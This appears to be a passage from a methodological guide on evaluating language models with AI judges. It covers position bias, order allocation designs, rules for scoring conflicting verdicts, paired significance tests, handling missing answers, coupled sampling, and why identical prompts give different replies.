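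In other studies, the seed determines which questions are used. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Du, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 prompts on random subsets of two benchmarks, using five seeds. The models always chose the most probable next piece of text, so the seed affected only which questions were in the subset. With 200 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, each of the three models had three different winning prompts across the five subsets. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, Mistral-7B had a different winning prompt on each subset. The weak prompts consistently ranked low, and most of the changes were among prompts with similar average scores.

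*There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) lists all seven seeds it used and what each controls. One seed selects the questions and another sets the order of the multiple-choice options. The generation seed, 1234, has no effect on the results because the models generate their answers without random sampling.

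## Should each pair be judged in one random order or in both?

With a fixed number of judge calls, an evaluator usually gets a more precise win rate by judging each question in one random order than by judging half as many questions in both orders. Using both orders is better when questions are scarce, when generating answers costs much more than judging them, or when the evaluator needs to know how often the judge's verdict changes with the order.

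### Four designs on ten questions

In the earlier ten-question example, X wins four questions in either order, Y wins two, and the order decides the other four. The list might alternate between factual and open-ended questions, with those four being numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8, all open-ended. On each of them, the judge picks whichever answer comes first.

| Design | Judge calls | X's win rate | Standard deviation across seeds |
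|---|---|---|---|
| A coin toss for each question | 10 | 40% to 80%, average 60% | 10.0 points |
| X first on exactly five questions, chosen at random | 10 | 40% to 80%, average 60% | 8.2 points |
| Strict alternation, starting with X first | 10 | always 40% | none |
| Both orders | 20 | always 60% | none |

Separate coin tosses favour neither system on average, but a single set of tosses can favour one of them. One seed in 16 puts X second on all four flipping questions, and X then gets 40%. Each question needs its own toss. If the evaluator tosses once and uses that order for every question, X gets either 40% or 80%, and adding questions doesn't average out the effect of that toss. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* also warns against reusing one random order for every batch of items.

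An exact half split guarantees that each system comes first equally often. It requires no extra calls, but it does require an even number of questions and a complete list before the draw. In the example, X comes second on all four flipping questions with 2.4% of seeds, down from 6.3%. X's five first places can still fall mostly on the factual questions, where order makes no difference. An evaluator who knows the question types can avoid this by splitting each type in half separately.

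Alternating the order gives the same even split without any randomness, but it fails in this example. X comes first on every factual question and second on every open-ended one, so it loses all four flips. Starting with Y instead would give X 80%. Repeating the evaluation can't reveal the problem, because the result is the same every time. Shuffling the questions before alternating turns the design into an exact half split. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) likewise shuffle the test scenarios before assigning several judges to them in rotation, so that the rotation can't line up with a pattern in the dataset.

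Judging each pair in both orders takes twice as many calls, but it gives each system one win on every question where the verdict flips with the order, so the allocation seed no longer matters. LOTUS's *Pairwise judge*, a function for comparing two columns of text, can run half its trials in each order, which requires an even number of trials. AG2's *Pairwise*, part of a toolkit for building AI agents, shows a language model both orders but gives human reviewers a single random one. This is sensible because a person may remember their first verdict when the same pair comes back.

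### What exact balance removes

For each question, let *d* be 1 if the first slot wins in both orders, −1 if the second slot does, and 0 if the order makes no difference. Let *s* be 1 if X comes first and −1 if it comes second. X's win rate from judging one order equals its win rate from judging both orders plus 1/(2*n*) times the sum of *d* × *s* over all *n* questions.

With coin tosses, the values of *s* are independent and the variance across seeds is F/(4*n*), as in the previous section. With an exact half split, putting X first on one question makes it slightly less likely to come first on any other, which gives a correlation of −1/(*n* − 1) between them. The variance becomes:

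variance with an exact half split = (F − *b*²) ÷ (4(*n* − 1))

Here *b* is the net tilt, the share of questions that flip to the first slot minus the share that flip to the second. In the example, F and *b* are both 0.4, so the variance is 0.24/36. Its square root is about 0.082, which is the 8.2 points in the table.

Exact balance therefore removes only the advantage that one slot has across the whole set. Chance still determines which questions flip and in which direction. If the flips divide evenly between the slots, *b* is zero and balance does not reduce the variance. Even if every flip goes to the same slot, balance removes only about a fraction F of the variance, which is at most about a quarter for a judge with a 24% flip rate.

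Judges differ widely in how much their flips favor one slot. *BayesJudge* (2026) compared judges on news summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the same slot in both orders 795 times, and 794 of those picks were for the second slot. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so 106 times, with 68 for the second slot. An exact split would help much more with Claude Haiku 4.5 than with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Experiments on related designs are consistent with this. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues compared rotating five judges with drawing a judge at random for each call. With five calls per question on MT-bench, rotation cut the variance of the scores by roughly 27 to 40%. Judges differ in overall strictness, and a balanced design cancels this kind of shared bias. By contrast, Xu and colleagues rotated the list of scores from which a judge chose, and found exact balance statistically indistinguishable from random ordering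 in 10 of 12 comparisons. Each text had ten readings, so the random orders may already have been close to balanced.

An exact split takes no extra work when the question list is final, so it is a reasonable default. The gain is too small to justify rebuilding an evaluation that already uses independent coin tosses.

### The same number of calls, spent two ways

Suppose an evaluator can make 2*n* judge calls, the judge never calls a tie, and questions are plentiful. The evaluator can use one random order on each of 2*n* questions or both orders on each of *n* questions. Both designs have the same expected win rate, *w*, so they differ only in precision.

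With one random order, X scores 1 or 0 on each question, and the variance per question is *w*(1 − *w*). With both orders, X scores 1 if it wins twice, ½ if the judge flips, and 0 if it loses twice. The share of questions X wins twice must be *w* − F/2, so the average squared score is *w* − F/2 + F/4, or *w* − F/4. Subtracting *w*² gives the variance per question, and dividing by the number of questions gives:

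one order, 2*n* questions: *w*(1 − *w*) ÷ 2*n*

both orders, *n* questions: (*w*(1 − *w*) − F/4) ÷ *n*

The first is smaller whenever F is below 2*w*(1 − *w*). For evenly matched systems, that threshold is one half.

Verdicts on two different questions disagree with probability 2*w*(1 − *w*), because they disagree only when one favors X and the other favors Y. If the two verdicts on the same question disagree less often than that, the second partly repeats the first, and a new question would have given the evaluator more information.

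Here are the standard errors for 1,000 calls with evenly matched systems, in percentage points:

| Flip rate | One random order, 1,000 questions | Both orders, 500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 40% | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 53% | 1.6 | 1.5 |

Of the eight judge settings in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, only DeepSeek-V3.1 with the article first had a flip rate above one half, at 53%. Even for that judge, one order per question would be more precise than both orders for the same number of judgments if each system came first in exactly half of the questions. With that split, judging both orders is more precise only when the flip rate exceeds 2*w*(1 − *w*) + *b*²/2, where *w* is a system's average win rate over the two orders and *b* is the difference between its win rates in the first and second slots. This threshold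 is about 63% for DeepSeek-V3.1 because nearly all its flips favored the first slot. The standard error would be 1.4 points from 1,000 questions in one order each, against 1.5 from 500 questions in both orders.

The threshold falls when one system is clearly better, to 42% at a win rate of 70% and 32% at 80%. Judges also tend to flip less when the answers differ more in quality, so one order may still be the better choice. Some flips come from the judge's randomness, but the comparison still holds if F counts every disagreement between the two verdicts and the calls are independent.

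An evaluator who judges 500 questions in both orders still has only 500 independent observations. Treating the 1,000 verdicts as independent would give a standard error of 1.6 points in every row, but at a flip rate of 24% the true figure is 1.9. Neither *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* nor *What Proves You Wrong* counts a reversed presentation as a separate observation.

### When both orders are worth the cost

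The equal-budget result assumes that another question is always available. MT-bench has only 80 questions, and once an evaluator has used them all, the remaining budget can only go toward more verdicts on the same answers. On a fixed set of 100 questions with evenly matched systems, judging each pair in both orders cuts the standard error from 5.0 points to 4.4 if the flip rate is 24%, and to 3.4 if it is 53%.

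Adding a question may also be expensive because both systems have to answer it. If producing the two answers costs as much as *c* judge calls, judging each pair in both orders is more precise for the same money when the flip rate F exceeds 4*w*(1 − *w*)/(*c* + 2). With *c* = 3 and evenly matched systems, the threshold is 20%, which is below every flip rate in the summary experiment. An agent that works for an hour on each task can easily cost far more than three judge calls.

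Using a single order also hides whether the judge is choosing by position or by answer. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* tested judges on 60 pairs of answers that were worded differently but built to meet the same checklist of requirements. Llama-3.1-8B named a winner in every call and Qwen2.5-14B in 99% of them, so with one order they would have looked almost identical. Reversing the answers showed that Llama picked the same slot both times on 58 pairs, while Qwen picked the same slot on 32 and the same answer on 27. Reversing a random sample of the pairs is enough to reveal such a difference, and the rest of the budget can go to new questions.

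The calculation also concerns an average over many questions. Someone who needs the right verdict on each pair, for example to choose which answer to send to a customer, can't rely on errors cancelling out. Even then, the measured gains from using both orders are modest. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested 18 judges and found that averaging both orders significantly improved the accuracy of only one, Gemini 3 Flash, by 6.1 points on one set of pairs. In *Joint Consistency* (2026), which used pairwise verdicts to select answers to mathematics problems, accuracy with both orders differed by only 0.22 points from the 96.8% average for a single order.

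### An early comparison on AlpacaEval

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) compared judging each pair in both orders with judging it in one random order, using AlpacaEval's instructions. It checked for cyclic preferences, where a judge prefers A to B and B to C but not A to C. The judges were GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which are now obsolete, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

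Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results reduced GPT-4-Turbo's cyclic preferences by 17 to 44% compared with random assignment. The reduction was smallest when all three models were close in quality. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, using both orders slightly increased cyclic preferences. The order affected at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three comparisons on more than 96% of instructions, so averaging often left its preference near 50%.

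How the study counted ties helps explain the weaker judge's result. It treated any averaged preference between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, and counted patterns such as "A beats B, but both tie with C" as cyclic. With swapping, GPT-3.5-Turbo had such patterns on 21 to 23% of instructions. Without the tie band, the figure was below 2%.

The two designs also used different numbers of judge calls. Swapping used four per pair, two in each order. To test random assignment in a tournament of 20 models, the researchers drew one of those four calls at random. Some of the benefit of swapping may therefore have come from averaging more calls, and the experiment doesn't show what the extra calls would have achieved on new instructions instead.

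### What to do when the two orders disagree

Judging in both orders leaves the evaluator with conflicting verdicts, and the rule for scoring them can move a win rate by many points. In *What Proves You Wrong*, the judge compared research proposals from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 200 contexts. GPT-5.2 won in both orders on 90, Claude won in both on 38, and on the other 72 the winner changed or the judge called at least one tie. Three simple rules give very different results:

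| Treatment of the 72 pairs | GPT-5.2's win rate |
|---|---|
| Half a win to each system | 63% |
| Discard them | 70% |
| Call them ties and count only outright wins | 45% |

Counting each conflict as half a win for each system gives the same result on average as random assignment, including the pull towards 50%. Discarding the conflicts removes that pull by assuming that they would have divided like the other pairs. This increases GPT-5.2's lead from 13 points to 20 but also the standard error from 2.7 to 4.0, so the evidence that GPT-5.2 is better hardly changes.

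The 45% in the last row could easily mislead readers, because Claude's figure under the same rule is 19%. AG2 counts a win only when both orders agree, but it also reports ties and position flips, which makes its results easier to interpret.

When a system wins in one order and ties in the other, the evaluation needs a rule for scoring the pair. *AlpaGasus* (2023), an early study of training models on less data, counted such pairs as wins. *What Proves You Wrong* grouped them with reversals and with pairs the judge called a tie in both orders, so its 72 unresolved pairs don't imply a flip rate of 36%.

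Some judges report a probability instead of a letter, and the evaluator can average the probabilities from the two orders. Suppose a judge gives X a 95% chance of being better when X comes first and 40% when it comes second. The verdicts conflict, but the average is 67.5%. If GPT-5.2 had received these probabilities in all 72 pairs, and every other verdict had been certain, its win rate would be 69%. Rounding each average to a whole win would raise that to 81%. Averaging uses information that the other rules discard, but it depends on the judge's confidence being reliable, and in *JEV-as-a-Judge* Gemini 3 Flash often flipped its verdict while confident.

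Graded verdicts raise a similar problem. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a study of the Arena-Hard benchmark, converts five possible verdicts into scores from −2 to 2 and averages the scores from the two orders. A strong win and a narrow loss average 0.5, which counts as a win in one of the study's measures and a tie in another. An unreadable verdict in either order removes the whole prompt, so if 2% of replies are unreadable, the comparison loses about 4% of prompts.

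The rule for scoring splits can even change which temperature looks better. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.6-27B voted four times on each pair at each temperature (1 and 0), twice in each order. Lowering the temperature raised the share of two-all splits from 19% to 39%. Accuracy fell by 1.9 points if a split counted as no decision, but rose by 8.0 if a coin toss settled it. Neither change was statistically significant, but the 9.8-point difference between them was. Most of the splits came from position bias. In 905 of the 929 splits at temperature 0, the judge chose the answer shown first all four times.

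Evaluators should therefore choose the rule before judging and publish the counts behind the win rate, so that readers can apply another rule. In *What Proves You Wrong*, the ranking of four models stayed the same when every unresolved pair counted as a tie. When each of those pairs went to the lower-ranked model, GPT-5.2 fell behind Claude and GLM-5 fell behind DeepSeek-V3.2, but GPT-5.2 and Claude both stayed ahead of the other two.

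### Checking that the answers really changed places

*What Proves You Wrong* found that 65 of the reversed prompts in its first batch still had the answers in their original positions. It reran those prompts with the answers correctly swapped before analysing any results.

Such an error can also make a judge look less consistent than it is. If the program reverses the key but doesn't swap the answers in the text, a judge that picks the same answer twice will appear to contradict itself, and the program will record real wins as conflicts.

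The Lit2Test benchmark now checks every reversed prompt before analysis. An evaluator can do the same by using checksums to confirm that the text under A in the first prompt matches the text under B in the second, and vice versa. The check should use the finished prompts sent to the judge, because a key can record a swap that never happened.

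## Why must the comparison be made question by question?

Two systems tend to do poorly on the same questions, so comparing them on each question removes much of the noise from the choice of questions. A pairwise verdict does this automatically, because the judge sees both answers to one question. When a judge scores each answer separately, the analyst has to match the scores by question afterwards.

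### The variance of a difference

Suppose systems X and Y each receive a score on every one of *n* questions. If SD is the standard deviation of a system's scores, the variance of the difference on a single question is:

variance of X − Y = SD(X)² + SD(Y)² − 2 × correlation × SD(X) × SD(Y)

The standard error of the average difference is the square root of this variance divided by *n*. With standard deviations of 0.5, a correlation of 0.5 and 400 questions, the variance is 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.25, and the standard error is √(0.25/400) = 0.025. An analyst who compares only the two averages omits the subtracted 0.25 and gets √(0.5/400) = 0.035. If X is ahead by 0.06, its lead is 2.4 standard errors when the scores are matched by question, which is significant at the usual 5% level, but only 1.7 when they are not, which isn't significant.

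Matching needs no extra data and leaves X's lead at 0.06. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it wherever it is practical, because even unrelated models' scores on individual questions are usually somewhat positively correlated. He also asks evaluators to publish the correlation so that readers can calculate the matched standard error from the two systems' separate ones.

The gain from matching by question can be modest. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small open models on 1,497 multiple-choice questions. Matching reduced the standard error of the difference between two models from about 1.6 points to 1.3. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly with or without matching, and only three of those five remained significant after correcting for testing all 15.

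Analysts of pairwise verdicts can make the opposite mistake by treating the two systems' win rates as independent. If X wins 60 of 100 questions and Y wins 40, each win rate has a standard error of 4.9 points. Every win for X is a loss for Y, so the correlation between the rates is −1 and the 20-point gap has a standard error of 9.8 points. Assuming independence would give 6.9. Analysts can avoid the problem by testing X's win rate against 50%.

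### The sign test

The simplest such test is the sign test, which uses only the numbers of wins and losses, leaving out ties. Its two-sided p-value is the probability that fair coin tosses would give a split at least as uneven. For 60 wins and 40 losses, this is about 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. For 61 wins and 39 losses, it is 0.035.

A one-sided test counts only splits in favour of one system and gives a p-value of 0.028 for 60 wins. That system must be chosen beforehand, because choosing it after seeing the results halves the p-value without any added evidence. *Latent Cache Flow* (2026), a study of how models can pass information to each other without text, used a one-sided test to check whether its method beat an older one.

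For answers that are either right or wrong, the same calculation is called McNemar's exact test. *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026) tested whether models could choose the right medical specialty for 546 patients. Google's Gemini was right and xAI's Grok wrong on 17 cases, and the reverse was true on 6, which gives a p-value of 0.035. The other 523 cases don't affect this result. This was one of four comparisons, and correcting for that raised the p-value to 0.104.

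Because ties don't count, the sign test can't show how large a difference is. With 60 wins, 40 losses and 900 ties, the p-value is still 0.057, but X's win rate is only 51%.

The test assumes that each decided question is a fair coin toss if the judge has no preference between the systems. Random allocation makes this true even for a judge that ignores the answers. Suppose the judge always picks the first slot. X wins exactly the questions on which it was shown first, so 60 wins means that X was shown first 60 times. A split at least that uneven, in either direction, occurs with 5.7% of seeds, which is the p-value. If the evaluator had always shown X first, the same judge would have given X all 100 wins, and the p-value would have been about 10⁻³⁰.

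The same holds for a judge that prefers the second slot on long questions and the first on short ones, or follows any other rule about slots, because the tosses are independent of the rule. With an exact half split, a judge that always picks the first slot gives X exactly 50 wins, so the test is conservative. A low p-value is therefore evidence that the verdicts depend on the systems' answers, though the judge may still be favouring its own style.

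### Five verdicts on one question

As with judging in both orders, repeated verdicts on one question don't count as separate questions. If two verdicts on the same question have correlation ρ, then *K* verdicts on each of *n* questions are worth this many independent ones:

effective number of verdicts = *nK* ÷ (1 + (*K* − 1)ρ)

With 100 questions, five verdicts per question and a correlation of 0.8 between verdicts on the same question, the effective number of verdicts is 500/4.2, or about 119. More repetition hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed *n*/ρ, where *n* is the number of questions and ρ is the correlation. In this example, that limit is 125.

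Suppose X wins 60% of the 500 verdicts. Treating the verdicts as independent gives a standard error of 2.2 points, which puts X's win rate 4.5 standard errors above 50%. The correct standard error is 4.6 points, which puts the win rate only 2.2 standard errors above 50%.

Correlations this high do occur. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate the same items ten times, and found that the ten ratings carried as much information as between one and two independent ratings. Treating them as independent typically made the standard error 2.7 times too small.

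The remedy is to average the verdicts on each question, then count each question once. An analyst who estimates uncertainty by resampling should likewise resample whole questions, as *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, does. *DRBENCHER* (2026), a test of research agents, instead took the majority result of three runs on each of its 268 questions before applying McNemar's test. That also counts each question once, but it treats two correct runs out of three the same as three.

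Treating related questions as independent can understate the standard error. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error was three times as large once he allowed for the shared passages. If an evaluation asks ten questions about each legal contract, the contract is the unit to average or resample.

Repeating a comparison is more useful when the systems write new answers each time, because this averages out the random variation in their answers as well as the judge's inconsistency. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the variation in answers prediction noise and distinguishes it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. In Miller's example, answers are either right or wrong and question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial. Collecting two answers to each question instead of one then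 cuts the variance of a system's score by a third, and collecting four cuts it by half. No number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest is data noise.

### MARO: one lead, three runs

*MARO* (Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues, 2026) followed this procedure with separately scored answers. MARO answers questions about Korean regional policy from 245 reports, using five language-model agents that plan, search, select, write and check. The researchers compared it with a simpler program that retrieves eight passages and answers in a single model call. Both systems answered 100 questions three times, and a judge model scored each answer's correctness from 0 to 2.

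MARO led by 0.150 in the first run, which could easily have been the published result. The systems tied in the second run, and MARO led by 0.030 in the third. Khoeurn and colleagues calculated the difference between the two systems' scores on each question in each run, averaged the three differences for each question, and then averaged over the questions. MARO's average lead was 0.060, with a 95% interval from −0.080 to 0.200.

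The question-level differences give little evidence for that lead. MARO did better on 23 questions, the simpler program did better on 15, and they tied on the other 62. A sign test on the questions that weren't tied gives a p-value of about 0.26. Comparing question by question also shows that the instability came mostly from MARO, whose score was the same in all three runs on only 79 questions, compared with 97 for the simpler program.

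The judge had also seen MARO's intermediate steps. When the researchers had the answers regraded without them, MARO trailed by 0.010, though it did better on 23 questions and worse on 21. The regrading also changed the server and hid the systems' source lists, so removing the steps may not be the only cause of the shift. In the same regrading, MARO led clearly on completeness, by 0.226.

### How pairs break

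If one of two files is missing a row, joining them by row number mismatches every pair from that point on. A pairwise judge would then compare answers to different questions, which someone would probably notice.

The mistake is much harder to see with separate scores. The average difference barely changes, because it is still the difference between the two averages. But the correlation disappears, and in the earlier example the standard error rises from 0.025 to 0.035. A correlation near zero between two similar systems is a good reason to check the join. Stable question IDs prevent the problem. *Latent Cache Flow* matched its files on the subject, the question's ID and the correct answer, which also guards against an ID that refers to different questions in the two files.

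Even when the question IDs are correct, joining on them alone mispairs rows if a question was run more than once. If each file contains three runs of question 12, the join pairs every run of X with every run of Y and produces nine rows instead of three. The analyst can join on the run number as well, then check that the number of rows equals the number of questions times the number of runs.

Missing answers are harder to handle because they are seldom missing at random. Hard questions lead to long answers, which are more likely to hit a time or length limit, and sensitive questions lead to refusals. Judges also refuse, and Bellibatlu and colleagues found that one judge declined a quarter of the prompts in a relevance task, while another declined none of them.

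Failed calls can be harmless when they are few and their cause is unrelated to the items. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), eight of 3,720 calls failed because one provider limited the rate of requests. The researchers reasonably compared languages only on items with valid answers in both.

Dropping every question that one system failed to answer can reverse a result. Suppose X answers all 100 questions, while Y times out on the 20 hardest. On the 80 that both answered, Y wins 44 and X wins 36. If the timeouts count as losses for Y, X leads 56 to 44.

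| Treatment of Y's 20 time-outs | X's wins | Y's wins | X's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the questions | 36 | 44 | 45% |
| Count them as ties | 36 | 44 | 46% |
| Count them as losses for Y | 56 | 44 | 56% |

Y looks better in the first row, but someone who needs answers to all 100 would be better served by X.

The effect is often smaller in practice. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, recalculated its scores using only the 187 of 222 questions for which all 17 models had returned text. The top model, Fable, rose from 72.3% to 73.5%, second-placed Gemini fell from 64.4% to 63.4%, and the first eight places stayed the same. Gemini's score could fall because this rule discards a good answer whenever any other model left that question blank.

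Matching can't repair a serious imbalance. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), models answered as people with different political views. Gemini often discussed an issue without giving the requested rating, for 47% of conservative characters and 37% of liberal ones. The estimated effect of ideology was 1.06 with all available ratings and 0.90 with matched ones. The researchers judged that matching hadn't solved the problem and left Gemini out of that part of the study.

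### A rule for missing answers

Before generating any answers, most evaluators could adopt these rules:

- **Connection errors and rate limits:** retry both systems' calls up to the same fixed number of times.
- **Refusals:** show them to the judge like any other answer. A refusal may be correct, as it was on the ten unanswerable questions in the MARO study.
- **Empty answers and time-outs:** count a loss for the system that failed, or a tie if both did.
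- **Missing verdicts:** retry the judge, then leave the question out of the main result and report how many there were.

Counting time-outs as losses makes sense only if the time limit is realistic. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) counted 185 of its 8,640 answers as failures because they had hit a length limit, but did not describe them as errors of reasoning. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) calculated accuracy over all 1,273 questions, counting failed first calls as wrong, and also compared models on only the questions both had answered. If two such calculations agree, the missing answers probably don't matter much.

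For a firmer check, the analyst can bound X's win rate by assuming first that X lost every missing result, then that it won every one. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) did this for differences between matched conditions. If judging had failed on 10 of 100 questions and X had won 50 of the other 90, its win rate would lie between 50% and 60%, so X could not be behind.

Khoeurn and colleagues bounded the effect of missing grades when they repeated their comparison with a different language model writing the answers. The judge returned no usable grade for five of MARO's 300 answers, but graded all of the simpler program's. All five were on two unanswerable questions, where the simpler program had full marks for refusing. MARO trailed by 0.118 on the questions with grades. Its deficit would have been 0.137 if the five ungraded answers had received the lowest possible score and 0.103 if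 they had received the highest, so the missing grades couldn't have changed which system was ahead.

### Giving both systems the same luck

Comparing models on the same questions removes noise from the choice of questions but not from the sampling of the answers. Even two identical copies of a model will sometimes give different answers to the same question, because each draws its words at random. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, proposed having both models sample their answers using the same random numbers.

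A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program called a sampler draws one. A common sampler adds a separate random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. If two models assign the same probabilities and their samplers use the same random numbers, the samplers pick the same token, so identical copies always give identical answers. Sharing the random numbers changes which answers are paired, but each model's own answers stay as varied as before.

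Suppose X answers a true-or-false question correctly 50% of the time and Y 60%. With separate random numbers, only X is right 20% of the time (0.5 × 0.4) and only Y is right 30% of the time (0.6 × 0.5). With shared numbers, Y is right whenever X is, so X is never the only one right, and Y is the only one right 10% of the time. Y leads by 10 points either way, but sharing numbers cuts the variance of the difference from 0.49 to 0.09, so estimating Y's lead on this question to a given precision takes less than a fifth as many samples.

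In general, for a given question:

variance with separate randomness = variance with shared randomness + 2 × covariance of the scores under shared randomness

The method helps only if the models tend to succeed and fail together when they share random numbers. Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested it on college computer science questions from MMLU. For Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, sharing random numbers reduced the number of samples needed to reach the same error by 40%. The reduction reached 75% for the most similar models and disappeared for very different ones.

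Pairwise win rates are less straightforward, because sharing randomness turns some wins into ties. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give ties no credit, and they show with three imaginary models that sharing randomness can then change the ranking. Their example has two equally common questions, each with one better and one worse answer. The table gives each model's chance of producing the better answer. The last column, which isn't in the paper, counts each tie as half a win.

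| Model | Better answer, question 1 | Better answer, question 2 | Win rate, separate randomness | Win rate, shared randomness | Ties as half, either method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 40% | 100% | 15.5% | 5.3% | 50.4% |
| M2 | 48% | 90% | 15.7% | 2.3% | 49.6% |
| M3 | 50% | 89% | 16.2% | 3.0% | 50.0% |

M1 ranks last with separate randomness and first with shared randomness. Lucky draws add about 13 points to the win rates of M2 and M3 but only 10 to M1's, and sharing the randomness removes these gains. Counting ties as half a win also puts M1 first, whichever way the models sample, because lucky wins are equally likely for both models in a pair and cancel out. This cancellation is guaranteed only when answers have two grades of quality. With three or more, the choice of sampling can change even these win rates.

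The change was smaller with real models. GPT-4o judged answers from six Llama models to 500 questions people had asked chatbots, with ten seeds per question. With separate randomness, an 8-billion-parameter model and a compressed copy of it were statistically tied for first, at 38.6% and 38.3%. With shared randomness, the original ranked first alone, at 36.7% to the copy's 35.6%. These win rates also gave ties no credit, and ties between the two models rose by 24% with shared randomness.

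The paper considers the comparison with shared randomness fairer because neither model can get ahead by luck. But when someone asks two chatbots the same question, their answers are sampled independently, and the ordinary win rate describes that situation.

To use the method, an evaluator needs the models' next-token probabilities and control of the sampler, which companies rarely give to outsiders. Sending the same generation seed to two companies' models isn't enough, because their samplers and vocabularies may differ. The models must share a vocabulary because each random number belongs to a particular token. Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest converting models with different vocabularies to work letter by letter, but the conversion relies on approximations that might change which model does better. For now, the method best suits a developer comparing two versions of the same model.

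## Will the same seed give the same result on a rerun?

The same allocation seed will give the same labels on a rerun if the program and the question list haven't changed. The verdicts may still differ, because a judge model can respond differently to identical prompts. The win rate usually changes much less than the individual verdicts do, but using another judge can change which system wins.

A result can therefore be reproducible in at least four senses:

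| What stays the same | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The labels | The allocation seed, the program and the question list, or a saved key |
| The verdicts | A judge that always gives the same reply to the same prompt |
| The win rate, within error | An unchanged judge whose random changes mostly cancel out |
| The conclusion, with another judge | A difference between the systems that both judges see in the same direction |

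### Why identical prompts get different replies

At temperature 0, the software always picks the model's highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should produce the same text every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why hosted models often produce different text anyway.

The cause begins with rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives the same result. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,238, which rounds to 1,240, so the total depends on the order of the additions. Real computers keep more digits, but a model performs an enormous number of additions for each token.

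A server processes requests together in batches, and the size of each batch depends on how busy the server is. The fastest way to split up the additions used to compute token scores depends on the batch size, so the same prompt can get slightly different scores at different times of day. This rarely matters, but when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one scores higher. Everything the model writes afterwards depends on that token, so the rest of the text can differ too.

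Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model 1,000 times, at temperature 0, to write about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often these switches happen. They ran a small Qwen model on the same text alone and in a batch of 32, and compared its top choice of next token at 32,640 points. The choice changed at 62 of them, or 0.19%, and always where the top two scores were within 0.05 of each other. Running the text alone twice produced no changes. If each token has a 0.19% chance of switching, a 300-token explanation has about a 43% chance of containing at least one switch, although most switches wouldn't change the verdict.

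Testing prompts of only one length can make a judge look deterministic when it isn't. In another of their experiments, batching affected the scores at more than half of the points when the text was 384 tokens long and the batch held 8 or 16 requests, but at 512 tokens it had no effect with any batch size they tried.

### What a generation seed can't fix

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a generation seed fixes the random numbers used to pick tokens at temperatures above 0, but doesn't prevent numerical differences in the model's scores. Suppose the seed produces the number 0.6300, and the software writes "A" if this is below the model's probability for A and "B" otherwise. If that probability is 0.6301 in one batch and 0.6299 in the next, the same seed gives A the first time and B the second.

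The study of AI-written medical notes, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, shows how little a careful seed scheme can achieve. Its program calculated a separate generation seed for every judgment:

seed = run seed × 100,000 + item number × 10 + sample number

With run seed 11, item number 7 and sample number 3, the judgment's seed is 1,100,073. No two judgments share a seed as long as each item has at most ten samples. The main judge's provider accepted the seeds, but when the researchers sent the same prompt again, they got different text at both temperature 0 and temperature 1.

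The verdict stayed the same in all four checks, which is encouraging but weak evidence, since a judge that changed its verdict in one check out of five would still pass all four 41% of the time. The researchers released the judges' full replies and advise anyone repeating the study to compare their verdicts and rates with the released ones, but not to expect identical text.

Software can remove the batch effect by always adding the numbers in the same order. With such software, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical. It is slower, though. In a separate test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), the programs that companies use to run models have begun to adopt this method. *DiFR* (2025) notes that it guarantees identical results only while the model, the software and the type of chip all stay the same. An evaluator who runs an open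 model can keep them the same, but a customer who sends prompts to a company's server usually can't.

Some judges don't offer temperature 0. In the summary experiment, GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120b changed their verdicts most between identical calls. Zarei and colleagues explain that GPT-5-mini has no temperature setting and that GPT-OSS-120b samples at random while it reasons.

### When the provider changes the judge

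A model's name may not identify one fixed model. For its main runs, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) requested "jev-latest", a name that the provider can point to a newer version at any time, and didn't log which version answered. A separate test on the same day did log it, and all 2,250 replies came from version 1.13.0. The main runs probably used this version too, but logging it would have made that certain.

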